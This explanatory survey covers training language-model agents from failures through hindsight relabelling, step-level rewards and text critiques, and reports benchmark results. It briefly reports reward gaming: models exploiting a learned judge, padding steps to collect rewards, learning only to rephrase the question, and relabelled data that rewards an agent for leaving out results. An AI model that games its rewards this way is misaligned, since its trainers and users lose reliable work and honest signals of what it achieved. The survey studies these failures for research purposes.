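Shopping agents face the same problem. Prices change, items sell out, and an agent that orders a part without checking whether it fits will sometimes get the right one. If the order is over budget, relabelling the attempt with a higher budget turns all of it into a good example, including the agent's failure to check the fit.

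### Writing the new goal in words

For some instructions, the new goal is easy to write. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains models on instructions with several requirements, such as a length, a format and certain keywords. When a response misses some requirements, the method deletes them from the instruction and trains on the response as a success. It also keeps the response as a failure under the original instruction. The two instructions differ only in the missed requirements, so the model can learn from the contrast what it got wrong.

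On IFEval, a test of instruction following, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 71.2% before training. Its score rose to 77.6% after training with a pass-or-fail reward, 79.1% with a reward for the share of requirements met, and 83.6% with relabelling. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, the same three methods gave 85.0%, 85.8% and 86.3%. The scores count only responses that meet every requirement, so relabelling helped with the full task even though the examples it added met only part of it.

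Results depended on which failures the method relabelled. The method normally favours varied responses early in training and nearly complete ones later. With random selection, Llama scored only 79.9% on IFEval, though on most of the other tests random selection kept about half of the method's advantage over the graded reward.

Most tasks don't come with a list of requirements, so a model has to work out what the agent achieved and then describe it. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) does this in four stages. The first sorts failures into six types, such as incomplete attempts, constraint violations and tool errors, and discards those with nothing to recover or with serious flaws such as invented observations. The second lists facts that the attempt established. In the third, GPT-4o-mini writes a request that the attempt would satisfy, and a different model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checks it against the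 full record. GPT-4o-mini gets up to three tries. If no request passes both models, the method can still bypass Qwen's check and accept one that GPT-4o-mini alone rated at four fifths of the usual confidence threshold.

The last stage turns the results into training data. The model learns to imitate each attempt as a response to its new request, and preference pairs teach it that the attempt fits the new request better than it fits the original.

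Ding tested this on WebArena, a set of 812 website tasks, and ToolBench, a set of tasks that use online services. On WebArena, the attempts used for training came from 612 tasks, and the test used the other 200. GPT-3.5-turbo produced 3,000 failures and 500 successes for training. The table shows success rates for two of the four models.

| Training data | GPT-4o, WebArena | Qwen2.5-7B, WebArena | Qwen2.5-7B, ToolBench |
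|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 8.2 | 44.6 |
| Failures with their original requests | 18.0 | 13.9 | 54.8 |
| Failures marked as failed | 18.6 | 14.5 | 55.6 |
| Successes only | 22.3 | 17.8 | 61.2 |
| Successes and relabelled failures | 29.9 | 26.5 | 72.6 |

Relabelling added 7.6 to 11.4 points over training on successes alone across all four models and both benchmarks. Both controls that used the failures without new requests did worse than training on successes alone, so the new requests seem to matter. Relabelling also helped a model trained only on WebArena attempts do better on ToolBench, where it scored 66.6% with relabelling and 57.1% without.

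Another control makes the result less clear-cut. When Ding paired the failed attempts with random requests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 20.4% on WebArena, 6.1 points below the full method and 2.6 points above successes alone. Close to a third of the 8.7-point gain therefore appeared even when the requests didn't fit the attempts. The model may have benefited simply from more examples of how to operate a website. This possibility is part of a wider problem in attributing gains to failures.

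Three human raters judged 97.1% of the accepted WebArena requests valid, and 96.0% of those from ToolBench. When GPT-4o-mini was the only checker, the WebArena figure was 94.1%. The difference between the two WebArena figures could be chance, since the raters found 4 invalid requests out of 137 in the first case and 10 out of 169 in the second.

One of Ding's two worked examples also looks wrong. A user asked for a software project's open issues that had not been updated in the last 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, kept the 8 updated in that period, and reported "8 open issues, all recent". The other 3 were presumably the answer. The new request is for all open issues with their labels and dates, and both models accepted it because the agent's first search had returned all 11. But the agent's final answer covers only 8, so training on this example would reward it for leaving out 3.

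Ding also trained four old models, GPT-4o, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which solved only 6.5% to 20.9% of the WebArena test tasks before training. Relabelling may recover less from the failures of stronger agents. When Ding collected new failures from the improved Qwen model, a second round of relabelling added 1.4 points and a third added 0.3. The share of failures that the method could relabel fell from 71.5% to 66.0%.

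### Rewriting the attempt, or running it again

AgentHER changes the request but leaves the attempt as it was, including any detours. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECHO, a method that rewrites the steps as well. After each attempt, the model names goals it could have reached, writes a short plan for each, and stores the plans in a memory that it reads during later tasks, while its weights stay the same. In one case, an agent failed to pick up a grey key but had seen a grey star on the way, so it stored directions to the star.

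In a text-based grid world with four rooms, ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than that of a standard agent and 42% higher than that of the next best method. Hu and colleagues gave 40 of the plans back to the agent, and 34 worked. ECHO did less well on questions that required contacting simulated colleagues. Reflexion, in which the agent writes comments on its own attempts, was 4.6% more accurate on these, although ECHO needed fewer messages than the standard agent. The grid world suits relabelling unusually well because each new task asks for a randomly chosen object in the same rooms, so directions to an object such as the star can help when a later task asks for it.

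*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that writes a new task for a failed attempt and then runs the agent again on that task. About half of the failures became successes this way. Because the agent has to succeed in a second run, its success is somewhat less likely to be luck. BREW extracts written recipes from the results, again without changing the weights.

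Kirtania and colleagues report that, with their best search method, relabelling raised success on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld from 56.8% to 61.7% for one set of models and from 65.8% to 68.3% for a stronger set. It added 3.4 points on a customer-service benchmark and 1.7 on spreadsheet tasks. Relabelling also increased the number of model calls needed to build the recipes by about 40%, partly because of the extra runs. They did not compare it with spending the same extra effort on ordinary attempts.

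### A stricter test, on robots

Nobody appears to have replicated AgentHER independently. Ding compared it with ECHO on WebArena using Qwen2.5-7B, and AgentHER reached 26.5% against ECHO's 21.6%. However, the version of ECHO tested was Ding's own adaptation, modified to produce training data.

The best later test of the underlying idea comes from robotics. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. When fewer than 80% of the attempts in a group succeed, a vision-language model watches one of the failures and writes an instruction that matches what the robot did, or answers "Nothing" if the robot did nothing of interest. The vision-language model then scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction, and GRPO trains the robot's model on both the original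 and the new scores.

Relabelling gives GRPO something to compare even when every attempt failed at the original task. In simulation, 70% to 80% of groups remained usable with relabelling, compared with 20% to 40% without it. On a real robot that had never managed to put a green container in a bowl, the success rate rose to 56% within 160 attempts with relabelling, compared with 22% for ordinary GRPO.

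Xu and colleagues ran unusually thorough controls. Rewording the original instruction, having the vision-language model rescore attempts at the original task, and assigning random rewards each helped only slightly. On a task of closing a microwave, success reached 94% with relabelling, but 0% when the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups and kept the attempts and rewards the same. In this setting, at least, the new instructions had to match the behaviour for relabelling to work.

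Xu and colleagues adapted an earlier method that imitates relabelled attempts, and it performed poorly. After 20 updates on one set of tasks, it reached 1.5%, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for their own method. AgentHER also relies heavily on imitation, but it works from stored attempts and uses real successes as well, so this result may not apply to it.

Relabelling is difficult to combine with policy gradients because the model chose its actions under one instruction and now trains on them under another. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) corrects for this exactly by weighting each step by the probability of the actions up to that point under the new goal, divided by their probability under the original one. In a long attempt, this weight is the product of many ratios, one for each action. In Xu and colleagues' data, the median product was about two in a trillion, and the exact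 correction did worse than GRPO without relabelling. Xu and colleagues instead use only the current step's ratio, which introduces some bias but keeps training stable.

### What the $52 order can and can't teach

Ding's own motivating example is an agent that searches seven suppliers and finds one just above a price cap. If the workshop's request becomes "buy this part for under $55", the $52 order is a correct example of searching, checking the fit, comparing prices and paying. An agent that rarely completes an order needs such examples. In AgentHER, constraint violations made up 31% of the WebArena failures and were among the most useful failures to relabel.

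However, the relabelled order doesn't show how to buy the part for under $50. If one of the seven suppliers charged $48, the agent should have chosen it, and training on the example now rewards the agent for choosing a more expensive one. If none of them charged less than $50, the agent should have reported that and bought nothing. AgentHER's preference pairs teach the model that this order is a worse response to "under $50" than to "under $55", but they don't include a better response to "under $50".

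Relabelling can still help indirectly with the original goal. Xu and colleagues' robot often grasped a roll of tape whatever the instruction said. Relabelling those attempts as "pick up the tape" taught it which instruction matched that behaviour, and it became better at picking up other things when asked. A purchasing agent might likewise learn to pay attention to the number in the request from many orders paired with limits that they met. This requires varied attempts. If the agent always buys the first part it finds, the relabelled examples will be accurate, but none will show it comparing prices.

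Other methods change the goal or prompt without treating the failure as an example to copy. After an attempt, *RELACE* (2026) tells the model that its task was to reach the page where it ended up, and uses the probability of each action under that goal to estimate how much credit the action deserves. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) changes the prompt before the attempt to give the model a better chance of solving the original problem, then corrects the update so that it applies to the original prompt.

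## The view that each step should be judged

Relabelling the $52 order rewards every step of the errand, including the bad choice of supplier, while an outcome-only reward penalises every step. Process supervision keeps the original goal and scores each step separately, so training can encourage the search, the fit check and the price comparison, and discourage only the choice of supplier that followed.

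Longer attempts make the problem worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, puts a single-turn reasoning attempt at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens and an agent's attempt at 100,000 to a million, over ten to a hundred turns or more. According to the survey, agents trained with equal credit for every action can repeat themselves, because the signal is too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones.

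Step labels also add information to the verdict. Marking the first mistake in a failed ten-step attempt adds at most log₂(10) bits, or about 3.3.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often human raters found a wrong step in the solution. One model correctly worked out that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, but wrote in its solution that "there are 2 days in a day".

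A 70-billion-parameter model produced 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer is right, while a process reward model learns from human labels to predict whether the steps so far are right.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers (%) | Wrong steps behind right answers (%) |
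|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
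| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The first four rows support the usual summary that training based only on answers leads to similar final answers but worse reasoning. The reasoning figures are rough, since the 19.8% could be from 7.9% to 31.7% depending on how one treats disagreements between raters. The "process" training in those rows imitates complete human solutions, which is different from scoring the steps of a failed attempt.

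The last two rows do compare step labels with outcome labels, and they show no real difference. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. Their outcome reward model matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Checking the steps was apparently easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. Their process reward model was also trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions.

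*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used far more labels and harder problems. The OpenAI team had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. To get more from each label, they mostly showed people wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly. In a smaller experiment, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

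They tested reward models by best-of-n selection, in which a fixed model writes n solutions to a problem, the reward model picks one, and a program checks the answer. Their process reward model scores a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, it did so for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

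Those two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on a smaller scale. They used their large process reward model instead of human labellers, and trained small reward models on identical solutions with different labels. The models trained on step labels performed better at every amount of data.

The advantage of judging each step depends on the baseline. One set of outcome labels came from checking the final answer, which counts a lucky answer as correct. Another came from the large model's verdict on the whole solution, which can mark a right answer wrong if the reasoning behind it is bad, and these labels worked noticeably better. Lightman and colleagues say it isn't clear which baseline is appropriate. They prefer the large model's verdicts because they think MATH arguably exaggerates the problem of lucky answers, but encourage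 readers to decide for themselves. The first baseline is closer to what trainers use for reinforcement learning with an answer checker.

By design, the experiment did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the solutions. It therefore shows that step labels help a reward model recognise a good solution, but it doesn't test whether they help another model learn from its own bad solutions.

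### Step labels without people

Human labels are expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced them with a definition that a program can apply: a step is good if the right answer is still reachable from it. The trainer cuts an attempt off after each step and has a model, called the completer, finish it several times from there. The label for step i is the share of continuations that succeed,

$$y_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

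where N is the number of continuations, a_j is the answer that continuation j reached and a* is the right answer. This is the soft label. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does.

Suppose one of the workshop's seven suppliers charges $48, and the trainer can restore the shopping sites to any earlier state. The table shows eight continuations from each point in the failed errand.

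| Attempt so far | Successes out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5 | | | |
| Opens seven suppliers' pages | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.125 |
| Checks the fit and compares prices | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Puts the $52 part in the basket | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | −0.625 |
| Pays | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |

When the agent puts the $52 part in the basket, the number of successful continuations falls from 6 of 8 to 1 of 8, a drop that chance rarely produces. The rise from 5 to 6 could easily be due to chance, because with only eight continuations a success rate of three quarters has a standard error of about 0.15.

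The hard label counts the mistaken step as good because, in one continuation, the model noticed the price, emptied the basket and bought the $48 part. This makes payment appear to be the first bad step. *Math-Shepherd* nevertheless used hard labels, mostly for convenience, with eight continuations per step on about 440,000 solutions.

### Why the change matters more than the level

The soft label may seem a natural reward for each step, but it mixes the quality of a step with the quality of the position the agent was already in. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, give an example from search, where a program keeps only the most promising partial solutions. Ranked by success rate, a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position can beat one that raises it by 0.20 from a weak position. They propose rewarding the change instead:

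$$A(s_h, a_h) = Q(s_h, a_h) - Q(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

where Q is the chance of eventual success after taking step a_h in state s_h. This is the advantage of a single step, and the last column of the table estimates it.

Rewarding the level also encourages padding. If the purchasing agent reloads a supplier's page ten times, its chance of success stays at 0.75, so it collects 0.75 ten times. Rewarding the change gives it nothing for reloading. The changes over a whole attempt add up to the final result minus the starting chance, here 0 − 0.625, however many steps the agent inserts. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by their level, estimated from a strong model's continuations, the trained model learned only to rephrase the question.

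However, if the continuations come from the model in training, the expected update is the same as with outcome rewards alone, because the policy gradient, averaged over enough attempts, already credits each step with its effect on the model's own chance of success. Accurate step advantages can still make the gradient estimate less noisy, which is valuable in long attempts.

Setlur and colleagues therefore take the continuations from a different model, which they call the prover. A very weak prover fails after any step and a very strong one succeeds after any step, so their results don't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Setlur and colleagues often use a prover that makes K tries and keeps the best, which turns a success rate of p into 1 − (1 − p)^K. If a mistake cuts the model's chance of success from 10% to 2%, the drop is only 0.08. With four tries the drop is 0.27, which is much easier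 to detect. With 128 tries it falls back to 0.08, because the prover nearly always recovers from the mistake.

In training, a second model learns to predict the prover's advantages, and its prediction is added to the outcome reward. On MATH, this raised the accuracy of Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by over 7% compared with outcome rewards alone, and matched their accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, so the method doesn't simply copy a stronger teacher. The trained model also solved more of the problems that the starting model had failed 256 times.

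### DeepSeek's objections

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It reports that they were useful for choosing among finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. The paper objects that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, that it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, and that a model in training will learn to exploit a learned judge. Retraining the judge takes more computation and complicates the process.

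Their own results give the objections some support. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rewarded only for correct answers and the right format, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. A model can therefore improve a great deal without step rewards, but this doesn't show that step rewards would have added nothing. The researchers also say their failure with the approach does not rule it out.

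Steps are hardest to define in long reasoning where a model tries an idea, drops it and starts again. Line breaks divide such text arbitrarily, and labels that stop at the first mistake leave out the model's work to correct it. An agent's work has more natural boundaries between steps. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), for example, treats each turn as a step, and its judge sees what the environment returned after the agent acted.

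The evidence on labelling largely supports DeepSeek. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models on labels from three sources and tested the models on best-of-8 selection and ProcessBench. In ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or determine that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

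| Source of step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A large language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels worked best for finding mistakes, even though there were the fewest of them, and labels from continuations worked worst. The order reversed on best-of-8, where none of the three beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Best-of-8 checks only the final answer, so it doesn't penalize a reward model for accepting bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

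A completer can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a reward model trained on continuations gives a high score to the claim that 481 is prime (it is 13 × 37) and a low score to a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 to 23. *SCAN* (2025) traces such errors mainly to the limits of the completer. Zhang and colleagues respond by keeping only the solutions where the continuations and a language model agree on where the first mistake is. A reward model trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the original, did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the continuation labels.

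Part of this dispute is about what makes a step good. Zhang and colleagues define a good step as a correct one, and by that standard a high score for the false claim "481 is prime" is an error. Setlur and colleagues want steps that make success more likely, even if some are trivial or wrong. By their standard, the claim does little harm if the answer doesn't depend on whether 481 is prime. A tutoring program needs correct steps, but the chance of success is a more sensible target for an agent that has to buy a part.

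The risk of exploitation is harder to remove. Rewarding changes prevents padding, but a model can still find steps that the judge overrates. *My FAULT* (2026) keeps the final result as the trusted signal and limits the credit for each step. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses step scores only to decide where to make additional attempts. The reward still depends on the outcome, so an inaccurate score wastes computation but doesn't directly reinforce a bad step.

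### Can outcome training teach a model to judge steps?

Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model had learned some ability to judge steps, and later work found the same in models that solve problems. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reasoning models find mistakes on ProcessBench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5 and QwQ-32B scored 83.7, while the best dedicated process reward model scored 78.3. Using that reward model to choose among the reasoning models' answers often did worse than a majority vote.

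The comparison is imperfect because the reasoning models think at length before judging and DeepSeek-R1 is much larger than the reward models. A training run on Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing. With outcome rewards alone, the model's ability to find mistakes rose along with its accuracy, and on the easier problems it rose faster, mostly within the first 80 updates. But when reasoning models ranked their own solutions to difficult problems, fewer than 10% of those they accepted were right.

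Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model that reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. Only that last prediction affects the reward. With 3,200 examples and no step labels, the ProcessBench score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters rose from 60.3 to 85.2. Written reasoning was essential, since after comparable training a variant that reasoned first had gained 13.9 points and one that gave only labels had gained 0.7.

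On agent tasks, the same training raised the model's accuracy at finding the first mistake only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent may fail because it skipped a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, so there may be no obviously wrong step to find. A model can also learn a shortcut that predicts the outcome without judging the steps correctly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at predicting outcomes while its step judgements got worse.

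This is good evidence that trainers can do without many expensive step labels, at least in mathematics. It is weaker evidence against step rewards, because a judge trained on outcomes could still supply them. Even if a model can recognise its mistakes, an update that penalises every token of a failed attempt doesn't use that ability.

### Step rewards against outcome rewards

The most relevant experiments train the same model with outcome rewards and with step rewards. *Math-Shepherd* does this with PPO, using a learned outcome reward model as the baseline. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) compares GRPO with Step-GRPO on writing software tests. A test succeeds only if it exposes a bug and gives the correct output.

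| Model and task | Outcome rewards (%) | Step rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| 7B model, bug-exposing tests | 25.2 | 27.7 |

The gains are consistent but small, between 0.8 and 2.5 points. A control in the software experiment pooled the same step scores into one number for the whole attempt and added that to the outcome reward. Pooling by the average or by the last step's score did worse than plain GRPO. Pooling by the product or the minimum, which let a single bad step lower the total, did better than plain GRPO but worse than Step-GRPO. So the scores helped most when each one applied only to its own step.

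The evidence for step rewards is mixed in long agent tasks, where the case for them ought to be strongest. *OpenClaw-RL* averages several judgements of each turn, adds the result to the outcome reward, and reports that this helps in long tasks. It also cites RLAnything, an earlier system that consistently beat outcome-only training on graphical interfaces, text games and programming.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) is less encouraging. GRPO-trained agents lose some of their advantage over the untrained model when they have less room to interact with the environment, so the paper tries two methods that assign credit more finely. PPO uses a second network to provide feedback during the attempt. GiGPO finds states that several attempts reached and compares what happened after each one's next action. Both methods helped on FrozenLake, a simple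 grid game, where the agents kept fairly steady gains as the interaction budget shrank. Neither was effective on multi-turn programming or database queries. The paper's explanation is that reliable step feedback is easy to get in the game but hard to get in realistic tasks.

Methods like GiGPO can also lack useful attempts to compare a step with. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when it compared only steps with identical histories, 33.7% of steps on WebShop and 44.5% on ALFWorld got no signal. Either no other attempt had reached the same point, or every attempt that reached it had the same result. The best design may also depend on the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, cites a study in which smaller models benefited from rewards introduced in stages, while larger ones learned faster from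 simpler dense rewards.

Differences in computation complicate all of these comparisons. An outcome label needs one check of the answer, while eight continuations from each of ten steps require 80 extra runs. Setlur and colleagues' sixfold saving is in training iterations, and their judge needs its own continuations before training starts. A fair test would let the outcome-only method use the same computation for more attempts. For the four steps of the $52 order, that could mean up to 32 more. At a success rate of 1%, adding 32 attempts to a group of eight would raise the chance of at least one success from about 8% to 33%.

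*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs fewer continuations by having a judge select a few states to run them from. But the trainer must still be able to return to those states. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that this requirement rules out such methods for robots, which nobody can reset at will. The same problem arises after an agent makes a purchase on a live shopping site.

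## The view that the failure should be explained in words

A step score can mark the choice of the $52 part as the mistake, but it doesn't show what was wrong with it or what the agent should have done instead. A sentence can explain both, as in "The total is $52 and the limit was $50; the fourth supplier charges $48." Many environments produce such text anyway. A program that crashes returns an error message, a failed test shows the expected output beside the actual one, and users tell a chatbot what it got wrong.

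Language models can already use explanations of their failures when those explanations are in context. In *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark in which models design algorithms that break a large problem into smaller ones, the first attempt failed in 119 cases. A second attempt from scratch solved 67 of these. When the model first read a judge's reasons for the rejection and wrote itself advice, the second attempt solved 94. The model could also see its failed program in this case, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. The benefit depended on the model. Within three attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 78 of 81 problems with explanations and 61 without, while GPT-6 Luna solved 75 with them and 76 without.

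Users usually want a good answer the first time, before anyone has written a critique. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reliably bring this about. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used GRPO to train a model on conversations with an attempt, a critique and a revision. On most of their tests, its first attempts were about as good as those of a model trained without critiques. Researchers have tried three ways of getting the benefit of the critique into the model's weights:

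- Retry training. The agent reads the critique and buys the $48 part. The trainer then removes the critique and trains the agent to produce this second attempt in response to the original request.
- Critique prediction. The agent sees the record of its failed order and learns to write the critique.
- Self-distillation. The agent doesn't try again. The trainer adds the critique to the prompt, has the model recompute the probabilities of the tokens in its failed attempt, and trains it to give those probabilities without the critique.

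### How self-distillation scores a failed attempt

Hübotter and colleagues call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. It uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student sees only the problem x. The teacher also sees feedback f, which can include an error message, a failed test, or a successful attempt from the same group. The teacher writes nothing new. At each point in the student's attempt y, it gives its own probabilities for the next token, and the loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from them:

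$$\mathcal{L}_{SDPO}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \mathrm{stopgrad}\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The stopgrad operator holds the teacher fixed during the update. Without it, the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

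The gradient has the form of a policy gradient in which every possible next token v has its own advantage:

$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely, negative if it makes the token less likely, and zero if it makes no difference.

In one example, Hübotter and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback was "Don't include n." A Python range stops just before its second number, so the `+ 1` wrongly includes n. The teacher's probabilities differed from the student's at the range and were similar almost everywhere else, although the teacher's prompt contained no corrected program. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation for the token that follows `range(1, n`.

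| Next token | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` (written) | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| `)` | 0.08 | 0.88 | +2.40 |
| Anything else | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

GRPO would penalise every token of this failed attempt equally, including the `def` at the start. SDPO focuses the penalty on the plus sign and directly raises the probability of the closing bracket, even though the student never wrote it. SDPO also adds little computation, because recomputing probabilities is much faster than generating another attempt.

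This advantage measures what the model would have preferred to write if it had seen the feedback, which may differ from what leads to success. If the feedback is misleading, or the model misreads it, training still moves the student towards the teacher. The teacher can also drift as the model changes. When Hübotter and colleagues gave the teacher the student's latest weights after every update, training eventually broke down, and accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1%. When they used a slowly moving average of the weights instead, accuracy reached 49.3%.

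### The original results

The main test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest-style programming problems. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. But Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only half of the unit tests. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* that on unseen problems GRPO improved the model while SDPO made it worse.

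In the original experiments, the researchers also varied what the teacher received. After 60 updates, the student scored 39.9% if the teacher received only error messages and failed tests, 42.6% if it received only a successful attempt from the same group, and 48.3% if it received both. So the error messages and failed tests added something that a correct solution didn't provide. Scoring each token separately also helped. When the researchers averaged the advantages over a whole attempt, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by less.

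On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. This comparison didn't test explanations in words, because the environments returned only pass or fail. The teacher's extra information was a successful attempt from the same group, so it had none when the whole group failed. The gap also depends heavily on Olmo3-7B-Instruct's chemistry results, which were 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. Across the other nine combinations of model and subject, the average gap was about one point.

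SDPO helped larger models more. With Qwen3-0.6B it was only slightly better than GRPO, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B it was worse. A model that can't use an error message to locate its mistake is a poor teacher. Mixing some of GRPO's advantage estimate into SDPO's helped the smallest Qwen3 model and slightly hurt the larger ones.

### Hints for a single turn

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses a more local form of self-distillation in a commercial product. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes training attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets the message "Tool not found" and continues. One bad call among hundreds barely affects the final reward.

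To correct the call, the trainer inserts a short hint at that turn, such as a reminder listing the available tools. The hint makes the wrong tool less likely and a valid one more likely. The update then moves the model towards these new probabilities for that turn only, while the ordinary reward still applies to the whole attempt. For the purchasing agent, the hint would be a reminder of the $50 limit when it chose a supplier.

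Cursor used such hints for coding style and communication as well as tool calls. It reports that Composer 2.5 is substantially better than Composer 2, but it also trained the new model on harder tasks and 25 times as many synthetic ones. Cursor evidently thought the method worth running at scale, but it published no separate measurement of the hints, so we don't know how much they contributed to the improvement.

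### Training on the revision or on the critique

Song and colleagues tested retry training and critique prediction on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with critiques written by the much larger Qwen3-235B. (They call retry training "self distillation", but their model trains on a new attempt instead of re-scoring the old one.)

Retry training needs a suitable baseline. Suppose one of eight first attempts succeeds and, after the critiques, all eight second attempts succeed. If the trainer compares the second attempts with each other, as GRPO would, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from a very useful set of critiques. Song and colleagues instead compare each second attempt y′ with the average reward of the first attempts y:

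$$A_i = R(y'_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(y_j)$$

The second attempts each get an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = +0.875. The updates stop only when the model no longer needs the critique.

The model writes its second attempt with the critique in its context but is trained on that attempt without the critique. As with relabelled instructions, correcting exactly for this mismatch means multiplying together a ratio of probabilities for every token, which made training unstable. Song and colleagues therefore leave the correction out and accept some bias.

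Critique prediction adds a second loss to ordinary reinforcement learning:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)$$

where c is the critique of attempt y. It may seem odd that learning to write critiques should improve a model's answers. But to predict "this is over the $50 limit" from the record of the order, a model has to compare the total with the limit, and the same comparison is useful when it chooses a supplier. Song and colleagues make a similar argument mathematically. In a simplified model, rare rewards change only a small part of what the network represents internally, and predicting critiques can change the rest.

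The table shows the accuracy of first attempts, in percent, with no critique available. The first three tests are reasoning puzzles.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with critique and revision | Retry training | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
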